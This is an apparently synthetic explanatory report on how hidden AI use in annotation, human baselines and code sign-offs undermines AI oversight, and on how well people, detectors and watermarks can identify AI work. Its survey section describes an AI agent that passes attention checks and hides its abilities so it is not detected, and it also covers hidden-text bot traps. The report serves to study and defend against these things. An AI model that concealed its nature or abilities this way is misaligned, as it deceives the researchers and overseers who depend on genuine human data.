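# Consequences for AI oversight when humans can no longer tell AI work from human work

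## Why oversight needs to know who did the work

AI oversight is the work people do to steer and check AI systems. People rate a system's answers during training, write the tests used to score it, take those tests themselves to provide a human score for comparison, and approve its work before anyone relies on it. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can write, answer questions and, with tools, carry out tasks. An LLM can now do much of this oversight work too. It can rate an answer, take a test or write a review, and the result often looks much like a person's work. People who use these ratings, scores and reviews mostly assume that a person produced them.

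Suppose an annotator, a person paid to label data or rate answers for training or testing AI, is comparing two answers from a chatbot in training. The user had asked how to tell his sister that he will miss her wedding. Answer A is four warm paragraphs with headings, and answer B is three plain sentences. The annotator is supposed to read both and click the better one, but instead pastes them into a different chatbot, which picks A, and then clicks A. The database records the annotator's number, the question, and a preference for A over B. This record is a hidden AI label, which is a label produced by an AI but recorded as human. The example is made up, but Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors who work on OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

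### From a click to a model

Human feedback means the ratings, comparisons and written answers that developers use to train a model. After its first stage of training, an LLM tends to reproduce whatever was in its data, including the harmful parts, and human feedback is the main way to correct this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, annotators rank several possible answers. Second, if more than one annotator judged the same answers, developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority vote. Third, developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer and can score answers no annotator has seen. Fourth, developers adjust the LLM to make it more likely to write answers the reward model scores highly.

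Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A reward model gives each answer a number, r. In the usual formulation, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

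P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Each time A is recorded as the winner, training raises r(A) slightly and lowers r(B) slightly, and the formula has no term for who chose A.

One row changes almost nothing, but many rows that lean the same way cause problems. LLMs used as judges tend to favour their own writing, which Lambert calls self-preference bias in *Lecture 7* of a course based on the same book. If enough annotators consult the same chatbot, the reward model will learn to favour the kind of answers that chatbot prefers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper about how working conditions distort annotators' choices, explains that the LLM then optimises against whatever the reward model has learned, errors included, and can amplify those errors. So the next model writes more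 answers like A. Developers also like to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are currently training, or a close relative of it, so the next batch of annotators will be choosing between answers that the earlier labels have already shaped.

None of this would be obvious from the finished model. People also tend to prefer long, nicely formatted answers, and Lambert lists this among the known biases of human preference data. A chatbot's wordiness might therefore come from either people or AI.

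### What the person is there for

In arrangements like this one, human authorship provides a judgement independent of the model, a standard for comparison, and someone accountable for the result. These are worth considering separately because they fail in different places.

The arithmetic behind Condorcet's jury theorem shows the value of independent judgments. If eleven people each pick the better answer 70% of the time and err independently, their majority will be correct about 92% of the time. If all eleven instead copy their answer from one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, their majority will be correct only 70% of the time. They will also always agree, and because developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good data, this second group would look more reliable. Their errors are correlated, meaning that they share mistakes more often than chance would produce.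 A model trained on their answers would learn the chatbot's mistakes as though they were human preferences. The same problem arises in review when a person who is supposed to catch an AI's errors relies on a similar AI to find them, since it may make the same errors.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score of 62% on one means very little without a human baseline, the score that unaided people reach on the same test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting how developers test models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the test the people took and the one the model took. These details matter because ten virologists with a search engine would set a different baseline from ten undergraduates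 without one. If some of the virologists put the questions to a chatbot that knows more than they do, the baseline rises towards the chatbot's score, and a model that has overtaken the experts may appear only to match them.

The remaining job is to answer for the result. A human sign-off is a named person's statement that they have checked a piece of work and accept responsibility for it, so others know whom to question or blame. The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of a widely used operating system, has an unusually explicit rule about this. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the origin of the code and the right to submit it. A human must review all the AI-generated code before adding the line, and takes full responsibility for the contribution.

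The kernel's rule requires a person to review the code, even if a person didn't write it. Nobody can tell from the finished patch whether that review happened. If the submitter left it to a chatbot, the sign-off line still names a person, but that person may have no idea why the code is right. Accountability then fails even if the code works.

### Kinds of AI use

"Using AI" can mean anything from assistance to full delegation. In AI assistance, a person consults an AI for part of a task, such as translating the instructions or rewording a comment, and submits the result as their own. In full delegation, an AI agent completes the whole task in the person's name. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that read a study's instructions, click through the consent form and fill in the questionnaire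 with little or no human involvement after launch. The paper places assistance and delegation on a continuum with no clear cutoff, and the wedding example shows why. The annotator did all the pasting and clicking by hand, as in assistance, but the chatbot made the single judgement that the task required.

Disclosed AI use is a separate issue, and very common. Many developers have an LLM make the comparisons instead of human annotators, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert says this has become the default, and estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building data for reward models, names the LLMs that labelled its data. The researchers gave those LLMs nearly the same written guideline as they gave their human annotators.

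If that is acceptable, what is wrong with the annotator's click? Mostly that the engineers cannot treat the label as what it is. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback: human preference data has a lot of noise and little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. Noise averages out as labels pile up. Bias stays. An engineer who believes that a dataset is human, and finds it wanting, will sensibly buy more of it, and more of it won't help. (The engineer will also have paid at least a hundred times the going rate for AI labels.)

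Disclosure works only when people do it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* ask contributors to state which tools they used and which portions the tools affected, and to include the prompts if a few short ones produced most of the code. In July 2026, on the project's mailing list, kernel developer Layton (2026) proposed dropping a separate requirement for a tag naming the AI model. Layton wrote that not everyone was adding the tag and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information.

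### Two meanings of "cannot tell"

When people say that AI work cannot be told from human work, they may mean that a careful reader who has only the work to go on does little better than guess. Or they may mean that no available test can tell them apart, whatever software, secret key or comparison data the tester has. The second claim is far stronger and does not follow from the first.

The clearest counterexample is a watermark, a statistical pattern that is added to AI output as the model generates it and that someone with the key can test for. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking methods, calls a watermark undetectable only if, without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the marked model's output from the original model's, even when the algorithm can choose each new prompt based on earlier replies. A reader couldn't detect such a watermark either, but someone with the key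 still could. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes schemes along these lines, in which one procedure generates the keys, another writes the marked text and a third verifies it.

A watermark can also be too weak to identify any single text reliably but strong enough for a test to estimate how many texts in a large collection carry it, as *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes. Suppose a key divides the vocabulary into green and red halves, and the model favours green so slightly that a 200-word text has 104 green words on average, where chance would give 100. Chance typically moves the count by about 7 in either direction, so the count from one text can't show whether it is marked. Across 10,000 texts, chance moves the average by only about 0.07. If three in ten of those texts are marked, the average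 will be about 101.2, which is too far above 100 to be explained by chance.

An annotator's click seems to be the hardest case, since a bare choice of A contains no prose for a detector to examine. A few hundred clicks from the same person might still show whether they copied an AI. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which whoever commissioned the labels puts the same questions to an LLM, groups the questions by the LLM's answer, and checks whether workers within each group still agree with one another more than chance would explain. People who thought about the questions tend to agree in ways the LLM's answers don't predict, while a worker who merely copies the LLM adds no such agreement and scores near zero. The method detected simulated cheating in real datasets, but it needs many answers from each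 worker, and Zhang and colleagues think it could miss someone who forms an honest view and then blends the AI's answer into it.

In some cases, no test will exist. A watermark helps only if whoever ran the model put one in, and the annotator may have used a chatbot without one. Still, the fact that work looks human to a reader is weak evidence about what a test could find.

### When origin matters

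For some work, it hardly matters who did it. A program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language step by step, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, though a person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Lambert gives simpler examples from training. Developers can automatically pair a correct answer in mathematics with an incorrect one, and a simple rule can check whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, as the user asked.

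Researchers who hire crowd workers seem to set roughly the same limit on AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology. Of the 120 whose views on acceptable use they tallied, 61 said some AI help was acceptable in certain situations, such as polishing grammar or looking up facts, and 14 said it never was. Velutharambath and colleagues advise restricting AI use in studies of attitudes, behaviour or personal experience.

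Preferences fall on that side of the line, although the reason developers want them matters. Sometimes annotators just stand in for the developers. Coyne quotes the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and screened annotators partly on how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. An AI could serve that purpose if someone had checked that it reliably reproduced those labels, but nobody has checked whatever chatbot an annotator happens to be using. At other times developers consult annotators as a representative sample of the public, with some standing to decide how the system should behave. Coyne calls this the authority model. Under it, a label carries weight because of who gave it, so even a chatbot that predicted the public's answers perfectly would not be a substitute for asking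 the public.

Asking people doesn't guarantee a real preference either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled view and form one on the spot from cues in the question. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a serious problem with human labels, but replacing them with a chatbot's answers doesn't fix it, because the chatbot cannot report a preference the annotator never formed.

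An unaided score clearly depends on who did the work. Suppose a participant in a human baseline submits the computer-checked proof described earlier, but a model wrote it. The proof is still correct, but the testers have learned nothing about what that person can do.

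## How well people and software can tell AI work from human work

Most readers cannot tell whether an AI wrote a text. The best software usually can if an AI wrote all of it, though it can fail for a while on text from a new model. Readers and software both have more trouble with text that a person and an AI wrote together, and they have almost no evidence for judging whether a person or an AI made a single click.

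### Ordinary readers

Readers already struggled to recognise text from older models. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, collects some earlier results. In six experiments, 4,600 participants judging AI-written self-presentations were right 50 to 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training people to recognise text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, raised their accuracy only to about 55%. With poetry, readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI's poems higher than human ones for rhythm and beauty.

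Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, found that people did better with short written answers to online questionnaires, which resemble the comments annotators write. People identified the author correctly 76% of the time. Lebrun and colleagues considered the remaining errors, about one answer in four, too many to keep the data clean.

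More recent studies mostly agree with the more pessimistic results. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Only two of their 24 estimates of how accurately people judge text were clearly above 50%. This count understates how well some people did, because Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each one judged. Two people who rated application statements for a physical therapy course were right 97% and 99% of the time, yet they don't count as clearly better than chance. But large studies also find little ability. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgements of news text and gave human and AI writing almost identical scores, even when the AI was a small model that anyone can download.

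Accuracy also depends on whether the text is true. Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) recognised 58.6% of the AI's fabricated stories as AI-written, but only 44.6% of its truthful ones. The lower rate matters more for oversight, because an annotator who secretly uses a good chatbot will mostly submit sensible work.

None of the studies that Ramos reviewed tested code, so these figures say little about whether a reviewer could recognise an AI's patch.

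In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to test whether readers fail to tell AI answers from human ones because there are no clues or because they overlook them. They collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. They then showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers, one human and one AI, and asked them to pick out either the AI's answer or the human's.

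People did better than chance, but less so with the newer model. On a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing, their score for finding the AI's answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5, and their score for finding the human's answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27. Most of the clues were still there in the GPT-5 answers, but people weren't using them. A simple statistical model using only features such as length, typos and punctuation separated the GPT-5 answers from the human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-5 itself, acting as judge, scored about 2 on the sensitivity scale.

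### People who write with AI

People who often write with LLMs can be good at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from newspapers and magazines, and an LLM wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The four freelancers who rarely or never used LLMs for writing were quite confident, but they flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. The five who often wrote with LLMs caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

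The inexperienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to have better grammar than LLMs. The experienced readers looked for particular words that LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes.

The panel had only five people, and the researchers chose them, though in a fairly convincing way. After one frequent user did almost perfectly in a first trial, the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well too. Individual members were much less reliable than the panel as a whole. One caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, a model released during the study, and another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch as AI.

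It is less clear whether this skill carries over to current models. Zhao and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, but no better at picking out the human's. Panels are also expensive. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per text, so a panel of five costs $10 per text, which is at the upper end of Lambert's estimate of what the human comparison being checked might itself cost.

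### Asking questions

A reader who can question the author might be expected to do better at telling AI work from human work. Schnell points out in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, that the interrogator in Alan Turing's test can follow up a suspicious answer with another question, which a reader of a finished essay can't do.

In practice, being able to question the AI doesn't help people much. In a 2024 version of the test, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, participants talked to one partner for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, against 67% for real people. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each participant held two five-minute conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to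 adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it only 36% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. This means much of the effect came from a prompt that anyone could write.

Judges may identify AI more reliably when they have more than five minutes. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, failed when judges had no time limit. But models with the right prompt passed as human even in 15-minute conversations, according to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. A developer who suspects that an annotator is a bot therefore can't be sure after a short conversation.

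### What detectors achieve

An AI-text detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether an AI wrote it. Tewari (2025), in *It's starting to look like we'll never come up with a good way...*, describes two main designs. One trains a classifier on many examples of human and AI writing, much as a spam filter learns from old email. The other measures how probable an LLM finds the exact words on the page, since a model tends to give high probability to text it could have written. (Checking for a watermark is a separate method.)

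A detector can miss AI work or wrongly flag human work. The share of human work it wrongly flags, called the false positive rate, used to be a serious problem. Lebrun and colleagues found the automatic detectors of the time unusable.

The best detection software is now very good at recognizing text that an AI wrote in full. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested software on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught about 97% of the fully AI texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts known to be human. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose LLM not specially trained for detection, also caught about 97% and flagged one of the human texts. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right about who wrote the text only 55% of the time when given the same prompt.

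A Pangram employee co-wrote the paper, but independent tests also find very few false accusations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and its rival GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on a set of texts from recent models, though zero errors in 200 is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 1.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and they rarely labelled one "AI". Both detectors also have a "mixed" label, and false positives rose sharply when the researchers counted it as AI use. Someone who treats "mixed" as an accusation will therefore accuse human writers falsely much more often than the advertised error rates suggest.

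### New models

Detectors' bigger weakness is that they miss AI work. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 LLM versions, released between 2023 and 2026, rewrite each of 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained their own detectors and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts.

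A detector trained on text from the same model version it was judging typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. In real use, text from a new model appears before anyone has trained a detector on it, so Nakajima and Mizuno also tested detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions. These still caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Those two models' vocabulary had also changed the most from their predecessors'. Detectors trained on the latest OpenAI models caught almost nothing by the older GPT-4.

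Keeping all the old detectors running doesn't solve this. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 together and flagged an abstract if any detector fired. This caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged about one human abstract in eight. A single detector trained on all 23 versions kept false positives below 1% but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

Pangram 3.3.2, which some conferences and journals have used to screen submissions, flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts as AI-written, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Pangram has since retired that version. A later one may do better on Muse-Glimmer but could still miss many rewrites by another model with an unfamiliar vocabulary.

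The result can also depend on the detector. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram gave different results for 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles. In 108 of those cases, Pangram detected AI use and GPTZero did not.

Pangram may have done so much worse here than in Desai and colleagues' test because the models, the Pangram versions and the texts were all different. Desai and colleagues' documents averaged 751 words, while the journal these abstracts came from limits them to 250, and Geng and Poibeau (2025) note in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that detectors tend to do worse on short text. The rewrites also kept the human authors' findings and arguments, so they were a mixture of human and AI work.

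### Mixed text

Text that mixes human and AI writing is the hardest kind to classify. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used 642 published abstracts and the LLM Gemini 3 Flash to test how the degree of AI involvement affects detection. When the model wrote a new abstract from the body of the article, the detector Pangram 3.2 missed fewer than 3% and another detector, GPTZero, missed about 15%. When the model only improved the wording of the existing abstract, Pangram missed 20 to 36% and GPTZero missed 51 to 62%.

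Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of AI-polished texts, which is an error rate if the rules allow authors to polish with AI and a success rate if they don't. Geng and Poibeau argue that researchers have never agreed on what "LLM-generated text" includes, and without an agreed definition, an error rate for mixed text has no fixed meaning. Desai and colleagues ran into this problem. Their datasets counted any text that had passed through an LLM as AI prose, even if the LLM had changed only about 2% of the words, while Pangram changes its label only after a certain amount of AI editing. They therefore did not score Pangram on human ideas in AI prose. The best LLM they tried, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the AI prose in such texts about 81% of the time.

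More data won't fully fix this, because the overseer often needs to know who made a judgement rather than who worded it. Suppose two annotators must explain why they preferred answer A. One reads both answers, forms a view, writes two clumsy sentences and asks a chatbot to tidy up the English. The other asks the chatbot which answer is better and puts its reasons in her own words. A detector of AI prose is more likely to flag the first annotator, who made the judgement without AI.

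Software can sometimes recognise borrowed ideas too. Desai and colleagues tested models on stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to an AI in 98% of these stories, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. But a story has characters, events and a structure, which give software far more to recognise than a two-sentence reason for preferring one option over another.

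All these figures are for text that nobody has tried to disguise, and disguise can make detection much harder.

### Who is wrongly flagged

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair comes from a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, which Schnell describes. They gave seven detectors 91 human-written TOEFL essays by non-native English speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays were now partly AI work.

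The likely cause was the use of perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for an LLM to predict. Several early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often stick to common words and familiar constructions. However, Schnell also describes work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays and found no disadvantage for non-native writers.

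The 61.3% figure is too old to describe current detectors, whose very low overall false positive rates make a similar rate unlikely today. But a low overall rate can hide a higher rate for a small group. If one group wrote 1% of the sample, and a detector wrongly flagged 2% of that group's work and nobody else's, the overall rate would be 0.02%, the same as Pangram's one in 5,000.

Differences between subjects are harder to interpret. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts. Neither detector flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Theologians may use AI more than chemists do, or some feature of recent theological prose may trigger false positives. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

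### The limit set by overlap

Even the best possible detector makes mistakes if people and AI sometimes write the same texts. Total variation (TV) measures how much their writing differs. It is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a person would write the text and the probability that an AI would. TV ranges from 0, when people and AI are equally likely to write each text, to 1, when no text could come from both.

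TV is also the largest gap that any detector can achieve between the share of AI texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. If TV is 0.1 and a detector wrongly flags 5% of human texts, it can catch at most 15% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues used this in 2023 to limit a detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

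AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The formula can be derived from a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the share of AI texts caught on the vertical axis. Both axes run from 0 to 1, so the graph is a square with an area of 1, and the AUROC is the area under the detector's curve. No curve can go above a 45-degree line that starts at height TV, so the area under it always excludes a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. The triangle's area is (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting that from 1 gives the bound. With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595.

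This shows only what would happen if TV became small, not that detection is impossible or soon will be, as some people believe. The tests suggest that TV is still large for whole texts. A detector can catch 97% of AI texts while flagging 0.01% of human ones only if TV for that collection is at least 0.97. Even with Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, a detector trained on them caught 97.4% at a 1% false positive rate. Pangram missed most of them because it had not learned the features that distinguish them from human texts. The GPT-5 answers that people failed to recognise also contained distinguishing features.

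That may change as models improve. There is also no single total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing to measure because, as Schnell stresses, a schoolchild and a lawyer write differently, and so do two LLMs with different prompts.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) gave another reply to the bound: collecting more text from the same source. If TV is above zero, enough independent samples will make detection as reliable as desired. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

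If human and AI work are equally common and the total variation distance between them is 0.1, the best possible detector classifies 55% of individual items correctly. If an annotator submits 200 items that are either all human work or all AI work, and the detector's errors are independent, its majority verdict will be correct about 92% of the time.

Real annotators can violate both conditions. In this example, the detector would label about 90 of an honest annotator's 200 items as AI, and about 110 of a full delegator's. Someone who used AI for 30% of the items would average 96 such labels, and the majority rule would catch them less than a third of the time. Errors may also be correlated. If the detector mistakes a person's careful second-language English for AI writing, it will tend to do so across all 200 items, and the majority vote will make a wrong accusation look well supported. Sometimes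 there are no more samples to collect, as when someone submits a single essay.

### What a flag means

The chance that a flagged piece of work is AI work depends on how common AI work is, as well as on the detector's error rates. For example, a detector might catch 90% of AI work and wrongly flag 2% of human work. If 5,000 of 10,000 submissions are AI work, it would flag 4,500 of them along with 100 human submissions, so about 98% of the flagged submissions would be AI work. If only 100 of the 10,000 are AI work, it would flag 90 of them along with 198 human submissions, and the share would fall to about 31%.

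| Share of submissions that are AI work | AI work flagged | Human work flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 35% | 3,150 | 130 | 96% |

If AI use is rare, most of the people this detector flags are innocent, but when a third of the work comes from AI, its flags are nearly always correct. An overseer therefore needs a rough idea of how common AI use is before acting on a flag. A score of "98% AI" can't replace that estimate, because, as Schnell points out, it might be the share of sentences that look AI-written or a raw model score on a scale from 0 to 100.

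At a false positive rate of 0.02%, which Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, the first row would have about 2 false flags instead of 198. Work that passes is harder to judge. Suppose 35% of the submissions come from a model that the detector misses 80% of the time, as Pangram did with Muse-Glimmer. About 2,800 AI submissions would pass, along with almost all of the 6,500 human ones. The overseer would learn very little from a pass, because 30% of the work that passed would still be AI work, compared with 35% of all submissions.

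### Why a click has no style

Detectors work on prose because a piece of writing contains hundreds of small choices, and an LLM's choices differ slightly from a person's. The annotator in the wedding example chose only between A and B, which gives a detector much less evidence.

For a single click, the total variation distance (TV) is the difference between how often people and the chatbot choose A. Suppose 60% of people who read the two answers would choose A, and the chatbot always does. If the annotator was equally likely to have used the chatbot or not, a click on A raises the probability that she used it from 50% to 62.5%. A click on B would show that she had not copied that chatbot. On an easier question, where 95% of people would choose A, a click on A raises the probability to just over 51%. A better detector could not change these numbers, because the click is the only information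 in the label.

Multiple-choice tests have the same problem, where it gets worse as people and models improve. A virologist and a chatbot that both answer a question correctly will submit the same letter.

A long series of clicks contains more information, which the method of Zhang and colleagues uses. Even then, someone who honestly agrees with the chatbot on every question leaves the same clicks as someone who copied it. Telling them apart requires evidence other than the labels they chose, such as a record of how they typed and moved around the page.

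## How much paid human input is made with AI

Most measurements of hidden AI use cover people paid to take surveys and do small tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The estimates range from 1% of submissions to nearly half the workers on one task, mainly because researchers have counted different things. The public evidence about contractors who train commercial models consists of a handful of leaked documents and interviews, none of which includes a rate.

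### A task that invited AI use

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives one of the earliest estimates, and one of the highest. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, which they expected to take about four minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers submitted 46 distinct summaries.

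Horta Ribeiro had used the same abstracts in a 2019 study, so the researchers already had human summaries from before ChatGPT. They had ChatGPT write 320 more and trained a detector to tell the two kinds apart. The detector was 99% accurate on summaries it had not seen. It labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries as AI work with the cutoff at a probability of 50%, and 15 with the cutoff at 98%. The often-repeated range of 33 to 46% reflects only this choice of cutoff. Allowing for the small sample as well, the share could be anywhere from 20 to 61%.

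The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which mostly supported the detector's labels. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the detector labelled all five as human. The other 41 summaries all involved some pasting, but this alone was weak evidence of AI use because workers often pasted phrases from the abstract. However, 13 of the pasted summaries had very little text in common with the abstract, and the detector labelled 10 of those as AI even at the stricter cutoff.

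Veselovsky and colleagues chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for an LLM. The instructions also work unchanged as a prompt, and many workers copied them. The researchers warned that the result might not hold for tasks less suited to an LLM.

The result did hold on another platform. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific a month later and estimated that 33 to 35% used an LLM. They repeated it with 720 workers, mainly to test ways of discouraging AI use (the strictest cut it by almost half), and afterwards asked whether they had used ChatGPT. Among workers who faced no restrictions, AI use was 27.6% according to the detector, but only 15.8% admitted it. Across the whole experiment, 31 workers left strong evidence of AI use, such as an implausibly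 fast finish or stray text from the ChatGPT page, and 11 of them admitted it.

### Whether agents are taking surveys

A worker who uses ChatGPT to write a summary still has to open the task and paste the summary in. Full delegation to AI removes those steps, so one person could in principle run many accounts at once.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent to show that AI can pass as a human survey respondent. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini model and took on 300 made-up identities, each with details such as age, income and education. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks, which are questions that survey researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also hid abilities that would have given it away, declining 97.7% of requests to do things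 that are easy for a chatbot and hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

The agent could also imitate a person's typing and mouse movements, but Westwood switched that off to save time when collecting these answers. The 99.8% is therefore evidence that the answers looked human, but not that the agent's behaviour on the page would have.

Westwood's study also does not show how many agents are taking surveys, and Westwood does not contend that they dominate survey panels. In a later reply to other researchers, Westwood and Samuel Frederick argued that contamination is real and substantial, citing an audit of typing speed and pasting on one platform.

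In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that an agent's ability to complete a survey is no evidence that many agents are doing so. An agent given a survey link has a fairly easy task. To earn money on a platform like Prolific, it would also need an account that passes the platform's identity and device checks, and it would have to behave believably across many studies. Westwood did not test whether an agent could do either. Rothschild and colleagues also criticize researchers for grouping such agents with people who get a chatbot's help on one or two questions, a different problem that arises much more easily.

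Of the five people who wrote this reply, Andrew Gordon works at Prolific and David Rothschild used to advise the company. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. The reply's main point is still right, though some of its other complaints are weaker. Its writers fault Westwood for withholding code, but according to Westwood's manuscript, the code for generating and analysing the answers is public, and only the scripts that submit answers automatically are not. They have a better case against Westwood and Frederick's audit, which they say did not provide the questionnaire, the sampling method or the steps of the analysis.

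*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. It is hard to know from that figure alone how many of them used AI. In the Mechanical Turk study, nearly 90% of the summaries involved pasting, but the detector attributed at most half of them to AI.

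### Testing the tests on people

To deal with this problem, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 tests for AI on respondents they could identify. They gave a survey containing the tests to 211 people in person and had several AI agents complete it. Some of the tests caught almost no agents. Others were so hard that more than 16% of the people failed them, and a researcher who used those online would have mistaken many people for AI.

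Five tests detected AI well. One looked for unusually fast or even typing, too few keystrokes, and odd patterns of pasting. Another gave tasks that are easy for an AI and hard for nearly everyone else. Two hid instructions in transparent text that an agent reads but a person doesn't see. The last was reCAPTCHA, software that websites use to spot bots. Zhang and colleagues counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as possible AI. This rule flagged 2.4% of the people they tested in person and every commercial agent working from simple instructions. They then ran the survey on seven platforms.

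| Where respondents came from | Number of respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
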